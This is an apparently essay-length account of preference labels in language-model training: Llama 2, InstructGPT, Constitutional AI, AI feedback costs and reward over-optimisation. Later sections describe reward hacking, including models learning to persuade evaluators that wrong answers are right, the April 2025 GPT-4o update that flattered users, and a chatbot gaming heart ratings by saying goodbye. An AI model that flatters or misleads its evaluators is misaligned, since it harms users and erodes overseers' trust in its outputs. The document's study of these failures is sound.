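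For each comparison, an annotator wrote a request, read two replies from different versions of the model and picked the better one. The annotator then rated how much better it was on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since a reply can be both helpful and dangerous. For safety, they switched entirely from demonstrations to preference labels even sooner, after a few thousand examples, because the model's safe replies were often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote.

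Meta also used the labels in a simpler way. For the first versions of the chat model, the largest model wrote several replies to each request, the reward model picked the best one, and Meta trained the model to imitate that reply. Only the last version added the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used. The comparisons thus gave Meta a large supply of demonstrations without people having to write them, and the smaller Llama 2 models learned from the largest model's replies too.

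### Why the labels have to be fresh

Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round of training, annotators compared replies from the latest versions. Feedback on the outputs of the model being trained is called on-policy data. Touvron and colleagues wanted it because a reward model quickly becomes less accurate on replies unlike those it was trained on, a problem Christiano and colleagues had already seen in their Atari experiments. OpenAI relied less on on-policy data for InstructGPT, since most of the replies its contractors ranked came from models trained only on demonstrations.

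In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert notes that developers use "on-policy" loosely, to include data from the same family of models. He adds that the need for such data "is not well documented", though several companies have described repeated rounds of collection as useful. Demonstrations do not have to come from the current model. A well-written answer to a question about tax law is still a good example after the model has improved, but a choice between two clumsy drafts is of little use once the model no longer writes that way.

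Labelling can therefore wait a day or a week, but a developer cannot store labels for years. Lambert describes contracts under which a vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks. Much of the early data may be poor, and if the developer's training software is not ready in time, the rest can become outdated before anyone uses it.

### Why comparisons beat Meta's expectations

Many of Meta's researchers had expected demonstrations to work better, because a written answer contains much more information than a choice between two. They changed their minds during the project. Reinforcement learning from preference labels turned out to be "highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". Touvron and colleagues offer three explanations:

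- Annotators differ in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns from their bad answers as well as their good ones. People disagree less when they compare two answers, so the reward model quickly learns to give bad answers low scores.
- Imitation limits a model to what the best annotators can write.
- The model sometimes tries an answer that no annotator would have thought of, and the annotators can still recognise that it is good. The researchers compare this to art, which many people can judge without being able to paint.

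These explanations are plausible, but they come from experience on one project, not a controlled test. Llama 2's final results show that the training process as a whole worked. On about 4,000 requests, none involving coding or reasoning, human raters preferred the largest chat model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called a tie 31.5% of the time. These results don't show how much the comparisons contributed relative to the demonstrations or the underlying model.

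A later study, *Balancing the Budget* (2025), did hold the budget fixed. It cites estimates of \$0.50 to \$1.00 for a human demonstration and \$0.67 for a human preference label, so a demonstration costs at most about one and a half times as much. Under most of the price ratios it simulated, the best strategy was to buy some demonstrations first and then spend a larger share of the budget on preference labels. Demonstrations were a good use of money mainly when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than labels. In mathematics, where a good answer looks very different from what an untrained model writes, spending even less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations made the later preference training much more effective.

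The study supports Meta's conclusion, although GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rather than people, produced its training data. It also suggests that the low price of labels is not the main reason they work. The prices are close, so most of the advantage must come from what the model learns from each label once it can already write a passable answer.

### How well people judge

The case for preference labels depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers agreed on which reply was better 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If all comparisons were equally difficult and there were no ties, each labeller would have picked the reply most labellers preferred about 84% of the time. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison, so by this estimate about one label in six went against the majority's choice.

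In the Reddit project, even the researchers who designed the task agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so carelessness cannot explain most of this disagreement. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. A reward model can still learn from such labels, because many of the errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, which is almost as often as one labeller agrees with another.

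How much people agree depends heavily on what they are judging. Touvron and colleagues measured agreement among the raters who evaluated the finished models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was between 0.70 and 0.95 for safety, and between 0.37 and 0.55 for helpfulness. Agreement on helpfulness was lowest when the two models were about equally good. Their helpfulness reward model was also less accurate on close comparisons. It matched the annotator's choice 81% of the time when the annotator had called one reply significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible.

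As the chat model improved, annotators also more often faced two good replies and marked the difference as negligible or said that they were unsure, so each label gave the developer less information. Saunders and colleagues had described a similar problem with blocking, where an improving program makes fewer of the mistakes that a Blocker needs to see. Either kind of human feedback therefore yields less per hour of work as the system gets better. Meta's safety testers, who tried to provoke harmful replies, had the same problem. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a tester at first found 1.8 successful prompts per hour, but only 0.45 after several rounds of training.

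### When the task is too hard for the judge

Preference labels teach a model what labellers approve of, which may differ from what is true or useful. In one harmless example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. It replied that nobody can predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect the resulting labels taught the model to hedge even when the answer was obvious.

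The problem gets worse when labellers cannot check an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with difficult questions and programming problems that had known solutions, so the researchers could compare human approval with correctness. Models trained on an imperfect reward learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them that wrong answers were right. The researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question task, their explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators chose "unsure".

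More labels from the same people would not solve this. Random labelling errors average out, but a shared tendency to trust confident explanations does not, and a larger dataset only teaches it to the reward model more reliably. Judging answers is easier than writing them as long as the judge can see what makes one answer better, but someone who cannot follow a program may be unable to tell whether it works.

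### The comparison that neither project made

Neither OpenAI nor Meta tested preference labels against interventions, such as having the same contractors edit the model's replies. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that comparisons were not necessarily the most efficient form of feedback and suggested that labellers could edit replies or write critiques of them. Meta later had annotators edit some of the replies for Llama 3.

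Critiques were hard to use with the smaller models of the time. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person comments on a draft, the model writes several revisions based on the comment, and the researchers train the model on the best one. This turns a comment into something close to an edit, but only if the model can follow the comment. When the researchers asked models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%.

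Touvron and colleagues' arguments against demonstrations apply only in part to edits. An annotator who writes an answer from scratch puts all of their habits into it, while one who corrects two sentences leaves the rest as the model wrote it. Edits also don't limit the model to the annotator's writing ability, because an annotator can correct a wrong date in a draft that is better than anything they could write. And since the edit starts from the model's draft, the model can still produce answers that no annotator would have thought of. Uneven writing remains a problem when an annotator rewrites most of the text, but such an edit is almost a demonstration.

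The setting also favoured preference labels. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each episode ended after one request and one reply, so the model never had to deal with the consequences of an earlier mistake, unlike the skidding car that Spencer and colleagues describe. Llama 2's conversations were longer, averaging about four turns, but an annotator could still read a typical 234-token reply in about a minute. The replies were also drafts for paid annotators, so a bad one harmed nobody and did not need to be blocked.

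Meta and OpenAI paid contractors for every judgement. Edits would probably have cost them more than choices, because a contractor would have had to read the reply and then improve it. But a user who needs an email will read the draft and correct it anyway, so choosing between two drafts is extra work.

The two projects suggest that once a language model can write acceptable answers, preference labels can improve it beyond what a modest set of demonstrations achieves. A reward model trained on those labels can also score far more replies than people could read. The improvement may carry over to tasks that the labels hardly covered. InstructGPT became better at following instructions in French and answering questions about code, though Ouyang and colleagues offer only selected examples of this. The two projects don't show whether labels are more efficient than edits, or whether labels would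 work as well for a robot or for an agent that spends hours on a task.

A good argument for preference labels over edits is that editing is partly writing, so it should run into the same limit as demonstrations, only later. Annotators will find less and less to correct once a model writes better than they do, but they may still be able to say which of two excellent drafts they prefer. Llama 2 reached that point with its safety replies after only a few thousand demonstrations. If models continue to improve, labels could gain the same advantage over edits that they now have over demonstrations. Edits would have no advantage on difficult tasks either, because a person who cannot find the bug in a program cannot fix it.

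The reply is convincing where people are less skilled than the model, but less so where they know something the model does not. Someone who changes the date in an email may be a worse writer than the model, but they know when they are free. A contractor comparing two well-written versions of that email cannot tell which one has the right date.

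## Preference labels produced by models: Constitutional AI and practice in 2026

Language models can now produce comparisons like those used to train InstructGPT and Llama 2 for a cent or two each, roughly a hundredth of what a person costs. Researchers call these labels AI feedback. If they are good enough, which someone still has to check, the price of human labour no longer limits how far preference labels scale.

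### What a human label costs

Lambert describes small six-week contracts that cost about $500,000. Buyers throw away part of the early batches while they and the vendor work out what counts as a good label. If all goes well, the data visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead, and some vendors have delivered only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reached a final model.

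Estimates of the price per label leave out most of this overhead. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) assume $1.30 per human sample. An earlier project had paid crowdworkers $60,000 or more to provoke harmful replies, and they divided that total by the number of samples. Simpler judgements are much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people decided whether TikTok comments were hate speech for $0.083 per comment, which is about 25 seconds of work at their pay of £9 an hour.

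Comparing two chatbot answers takes longer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest recent public datasets of such comparisons, built at the chip company NVIDIA. The conversation and two replies in a sample average about 6,000 characters in total, or roughly a thousand words. Three to five of the more than 6,400 annotators judged each of the 40,476 samples and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. Agreement was very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the researchers had already removed outlying judgements and the samples on which people disagreed most.

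Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. Many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human labels.

### Constitutional AI: the model rewrites, then judges

The first large case of AI feedback came from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without asking people to label harmful replies. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and started from a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. In the first stage, this model corrects itself:

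1. The model answers a request designed to provoke harm. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends a (fictional) hacking app.
2. Software picks a principle at random and asks the model what is wrong with the answer. The model replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The software asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model now advises against hacking.
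4. The software repeats the second and third steps, drawing a new principle each time, until it has four revisions.

The researchers did this for 182,831 requests. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh language model to imitate the revisions. They also trained it on ordinary helpful answers so that it would remain useful.

This stage automates editing, so the developer gets the full text of a better answer without a person having to write it. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm, and large models did about as well without critiques. Reward models trained on human labels scored each further revision as more harmless but less helpful.

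The second stage works like RLHF, except that a model chooses between the replies. The model from the first stage writes two replies to each request. A separate feedback model then reads the conversation, one of the principles and both replies, marked A and B. One principle asks which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The software records the probability $p$ that the feedback model assigns to the letter A. This label contains more information than a person's click, and the reward model's loss changes accordingly:

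$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=p$, which means a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a label of 0.8, this gap is 1.39. For a label of 1, it is infinite, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they let the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant gave more extreme replies. They fixed this by forcing every label into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which limits the target gap for any pair to 0.41.

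The feedback model produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People still supplied 135,296 for helpfulness, so a little over half of the comparisons came from the model.

Crowdworkers then compared the assistants. After the first stage alone, the assistant was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. After the second stage, it was less harmful than both. Adding the judging clearly reduced harm more than rewriting alone, but this doesn't show whether labels work better than edits, because the second stage built on the first.

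The comparison with human labels also has a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. The people who labelled the earlier data were told only to pick the more harmless reply, and they often rewarded evasive refusals. The crowdworkers who judged the finished assistants were told to prefer a reply that explained its objection. The assistant trained on human labels was therefore judged by a standard it had not been trained on. AI feedback makes it easier to change the standard, because a developer can rewrite a principle and have the model relabel everything, whereas new human labels cost as much as the old ones did.

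Assistants could still be over-trained on AI labels. Those trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurances to most replies, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a more direct test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained the same small model twice, once on human labels and once on labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 L. People preferred summaries from the version trained on human labels to the starting model's 73% of the time, and summaries from the version trained on AI labels 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. When requests invited harm, people rated 76% of the replies harmless after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels.

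Lee and colleagues put the cost at $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one. These figures are now history, and they were rough even then, since the AI price uses GPT-4's rates although PaLM 2 did the labelling. Prices have fallen a good deal since:

| Source | Judgement | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | Better of two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Hate speech or not | $0.083 | $0.001 |
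| Banerjee and colleagues | Better of two chat replies | $1.30 | $0.010 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Better of two summaries | $1.30 | $0.019 |

The last two model prices include writing the conversations and replies as well as judging them. For the chat data, the writing cost about $16. The judging cost $1,053 because a larger model voted 32 times on each pair.

PaLM 2 L chose the same summary as the human labeller 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in OpenAI's Reddit project, but the comparison favours the model because they kept only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, while the human figures include difficult pairs. Smaller models did worse, and the smallest agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. The smallest model also had a strong position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries,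 it chose the same position again in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the largest model. They reduced this bias by asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model and had the labelling model score every new reply. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the usual method with the same labelling model. Scoring replies as they are produced avoids the stale labels that made Meta collect new comparisons every week, but no team of human annotators could work fast enough to do it.

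These tests gave both methods the same number of labels, but Banerjee and colleagues gave them the same amount of money, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A budget of $100 buys 76 human samples or nearly 10,000 model-made ones. The model-made data improved the models quickly, but the gains levelled off after a few hundred dollars. For helpfulness, human data from HelpSteer3 became competitive only at $13,000, where it overtook the best model-made result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never caught up. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20% after $300 of human data, and the model needed about 6,000 samples to recover.

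This is strong evidence for model-made datasets but weaker evidence for AI judgement. The model-made samples contained new replies as well as new labels, and every model first learned to imitate the preferred replies. The human summary data date from 2020, so part of the difference may come from the newer replies being better text to imitate. Another language model scored the results. It agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but both annotators were study authors and checked only 50 comparisons per task.

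Human preference data also vary in quality. Banerjee and colleagues tested a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and every model trained on it got worse. Such votes are implicit feedback, which developers infer from what users already do. Comments can get votes for being funny or visible as well as for being helpful.

### Combining human and AI labels

Simply pooling human and AI labels has not helped much. Lee and colleagues saw no gain from adding AI labels to human ones. Banerjee and colleagues tried several ways of splitting $13,000 between the two sources, and on average no mixture beat the better source alone.

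The leading companies have not published how they combine human and AI preference data, and Lambert says the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. He adds that much of the other human work now goes into writing requests and difficult tasks. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, even though they could use the strongest models as labellers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a recipe that gives the labelling models nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples from a trusted set.

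Asking people only when a model's label is doubtful may work better. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, tested this approach with a method called ROVED on a simulated robot arm that opens doors and drawers. An embedding model, a network that measures how well a camera image matches a description such as "open the door", scores every image in two clips of the robot's behaviour and labels the clip with the higher total as better. These labels cost almost nothing, but robots trained on them alone hardly ever succeeded.

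ROVED therefore compares each cheap label with the prediction of the reward model it is training. Let $P$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the clip the embedding model chose. The disagreement between them is $-\ln P$, and the software treats it in one of three ways:

- If the disagreement is small, the software accepts the label. The limit changes during training.
- If it exceeds $3\ln 10$, which means that $P$ is below one in a thousand, the software assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
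- If it lies in between, the software may send the pair to an "oracle", which can be a person or a large model. Every 3,000 steps, up to 32 pairs go to the oracle.

The oracle's answers train the reward model and also correct the embedding model, so the embedding model's labels improve over time. On most tasks, ROVED needed half as many queries to match an earlier method that sent every pair to the oracle. On opening a drawer, it needed 80% fewer. Reusing a corrected embedding model on a related task reduced the queries needed there by 75% to 90%. In the best case, 2,500 queries achieved what had otherwise taken 25,000. At the speed of the contractors who compared Atari clips, labelling would then take about 2 to 3.5 hours instead of 21 to 35.

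This is only an estimate, because the study describes no human annotators and counts queries instead of hours. People might also make more mistakes than usual on these pairs if the pairs that are hard for the software to label are hard for them too. Still, choosing pairs by uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random, which may explain why ROVED gained from combining labels when simple mixtures did not.

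A large model used as the oracle still has to be queried selectively, because each query takes time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took about five seconds per query, no faster than the Atari contractors, while the embedding model took less than a hundredth of a second.

### Where automatic checks replace preferences

Some tasks don't need a judge, because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. Wang and colleagues note that developers now use such checks as the reward when they train models on mathematics, logic and competitive programming. These checks require no new labels when the policy changes, and a confident explanation cannot make a wrong answer pass.

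Developers can also use checks to produce preference pairs, as Lambert explains, by marking a correct answer as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. To teach precise instruction following, a developer might ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then ask again without that condition. The developer then pairs both poems with the full request, marking the first as preferred and the second as rejected.

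A check covers only what someone has specified. No test can decide whether a story has a good plot, and even good code has to be more than correct. The annotators for HelpSteer3 were asked to consider whether code had enough comments and a suitable style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on their code labels picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs on JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge answers, where guessing gives 50%. Such labels are therefore a poor substitute for tests, but they can teach readability, which tests alone would not. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes preference labels as most useful for intuitions that people can express easily but cannot easily turn into rules.

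Rubrics fall between the two. They are lists of written criteria that a model uses to check each reply. Lambert describes them as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers. They are still AI feedback, but the model answers more specific questions.

The spread of automatic checks also weakens the case for preference labels based on their track record. A recent model's skill at mathematics or programming may come partly from training with such checks, so its success is weaker evidence for preference labels than ChatGPT's was.

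### Does AI feedback only move the problem?

One objection is that somebody still has to supervise the labelling model. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) notes that the commercial models other developers use as labellers rely heavily on human annotation. A labelling model's mistakes also end up in its labels. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 picked the right answer 86% of the time on one standard test, well below the best reward models trained on careful human labels, and that it favours its own answers and those of models trained to sound like it. Repeated votes do not remove such a bias, just as extra human labels do not, so a judge can be biased even when its votes are consistent. In Banerjee and colleagues' chat data, the judge agreed with its own majority vote 92% of the time.

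Moving the problem to a labelling model can still make it smaller, because people can train and check that model once and then use it for millions of comparisons. They can also read and debate 16 principles, which nobody can do with 100,000 separate choices. The labelling model doesn't have to be better than the model it trains. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the same model wrote the replies and scored them, and people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. AI labels also don't always come from a model trained on human preferences. In Anthropic's main experiments, the feedback model usually had no RLHF training, so it drew on what it had learned from ordinary text, plus a few examples from the researchers.

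Human labels are imperfect too. A reward model trained on the English part of HelpSteer3 chose the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was longer.

The reply works best when people can check a sample of the labels and agree on what is right, such as whether an answer helps a burglar. It is much weaker when mistakes are hard to spot or have serious consequences. Lee and colleagues themselves say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

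Cheap models don't give labels an advantage over edits, since the first stage of Constitutional AI automated the editing too. But neither models nor contractors can supply the user's own knowledge of what they wanted, which makes feedback from users attractive, provided it measures the right thing.

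## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what users' approval failed to show

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on ratings from ChatGPT's own users. The company started to withdraw the update four days after its release began. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how it uncritically praised virtually any idea and supported users' delusions. In one widely shared exchange, ChatGPT congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

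### From thumbs to rollback

OpenAI published an explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

The last stage of GPT-4o's training is reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings differ slightly from preference labels, because the user rates one reply without comparing it with another. They are explicit feedback, since people press the buttons to judge the reply. OpenAI doesn't pay for the ratings, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

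OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Neither post gives the weight of the thumbs signal or a test that isolates its effect, so the signal probably contributed to the problem but has not been shown to be the only cause.

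OpenAI had checked the update in three ways before releasing it. Results from its offline tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. In a live comparison, or A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's own expert testers talked to the model at length, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not on their list of things to look for. No launch test measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

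The live comparison could not independently check the new reward. OpenAI judged the update by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. It had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so it could expect good results whether or not the replies had become more useful.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

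OpenAI then announced that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing and an optional trial phase for volunteers. In its first post, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change may not be enough, since flattery can also make users return.

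### Better at first, then worse

Part of the danger exists with any reward model, even one trained on honest and careful labels, because it only approximates what people want. As training pushes the policy towards higher scores, its replies at first also get closer to what people want. Later, training favours replies that score well without being good, so true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

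Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model generates $n$ replies and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. They then scored the results with the gold model.

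With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The gain in gold score then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The constant $a$ describes the early improvement and $b$ the growing damage. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, about 37% of the way to the point where nothing is left of it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

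Larger reward models and more labels both raised the gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The drift penalty that OpenAI and Meta used for InstructGPT and Llama 2 did not measurably raise the peak score. It only made training stop earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Fresh labels should help more. If a developer trains a new reward model in each of $k$ rounds, and every round follows the same formula, the best achievable gain is $k$ times as large as with one round. This can hold only up to some number of rounds, but it is a reason to collect labels in weekly batches, as Meta did.

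Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true standard and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also accurately described models trained with direct preference losses.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This expression by itself rises by only 40% when the number of labels increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

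None of these experiments reproduces what probably went wrong with GPT-4o, because they treat the gold model's preferences as correct by definition and measure only how badly a reward model copies them. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since real labellers may choose a reply that only appears to be what they want. If users enjoy flattery, a chatbot trained with a reward model that perfectly predicted every thumbs-up and thumbs-down would still learn to flatter them.

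### How a slight bias becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and labellers choose a reply that agrees with it over one that corrects it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then earns a reward 0.2 points higher than correction. In the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, the probability of each reply is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies have one reward and all correcting replies another, training therefore changes the odds of agreement to

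$$\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct})}\; e^{(r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{correct}})/\beta}$$

If the model agreed in 10% of its replies before training, it will agree in 45% of them with $\beta = 0.1$ and in 86% with $\beta = 0.05$. Real training may not reach these theoretical end points, but a preference too weak to notice in any single judgement can become the model's usual behaviour in this way.

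Shapira and colleagues then looked for such a gap in publicly available reward models. They took questions with known answers and added a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling selected more sycophantic answers on those prompts and more truthful answers on the others.

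People seem to like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, both when they read about a hypothetical conflict and when they talked to the model themselves. The version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility. People therefore gave higher ratings to replies that did not serve them better.

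### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta tried something similar to OpenAI's update and published the numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users can attach to the company's chatbot's replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, including 100,000 with hearts, which at the usual rate came from about 100 million replies. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, changing only the weight of this reward and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

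| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Part of it may have come from saying goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the highest weight learned to end conversations for no reason, and sometimes said goodbye in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

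The reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and its main effect was to make the chatbot more cheerful. Even a change in tone may affect accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 when the user stated a false belief.

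### More labels or more weight

Collecting more labels of a kind that is easy to collect generally amplifies their bias as well as their benefit, but at Meta the harm came from the weight given to hearts in training, not the number of labels. All three versions of the model came from the same data, and the one trained with the higher weight on hearts lost more helpfulness and said goodbye more often. With a weight of 0.1, the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes and only a small loss of helpfulness. A developer can therefore collect this kind of feedback in bulk and limit its influence, as long as another signal measures what it misses.

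The number of labels still matters indirectly. According to Aouad and colleagues, a developer should let the policy drift further when there are more comparisons to learn from, because random errors then do less harm. But further drift can amplify a bias that the labellers share. A developer who follows this rule with biased labels could therefore make the bias worse by collecting more labels. This conclusion combines two theoretical results, and nobody has tested it on a deployed assistant.

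Other evidence suggests that preference labels are blamed too much for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found that the reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, so training on labels can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every published checkpoint of models whose whole training process is open. It concludes that the behaviour arises mainly in pre-training and in the stage where the model imitates example replies. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' mechanism, because optimisation can only amplify agreement that the model already shows some of the time. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, which concerns why sycophancy increased in one update, not where it first came from. But it makes the update's other changes, such as the fresher data, harder to rule out as causes.

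### Who would have corrected the flattery

User interventions would probably not have caught the problem. People have to notice a fault before they can correct it, and Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the sycophantic replies were better. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and is told the plan is brilliant has no draft to fix, and is unlikely to rewrite the answer to make it more critical. Methods that treat uncorrected replies as approved would even count the flattery as a success.

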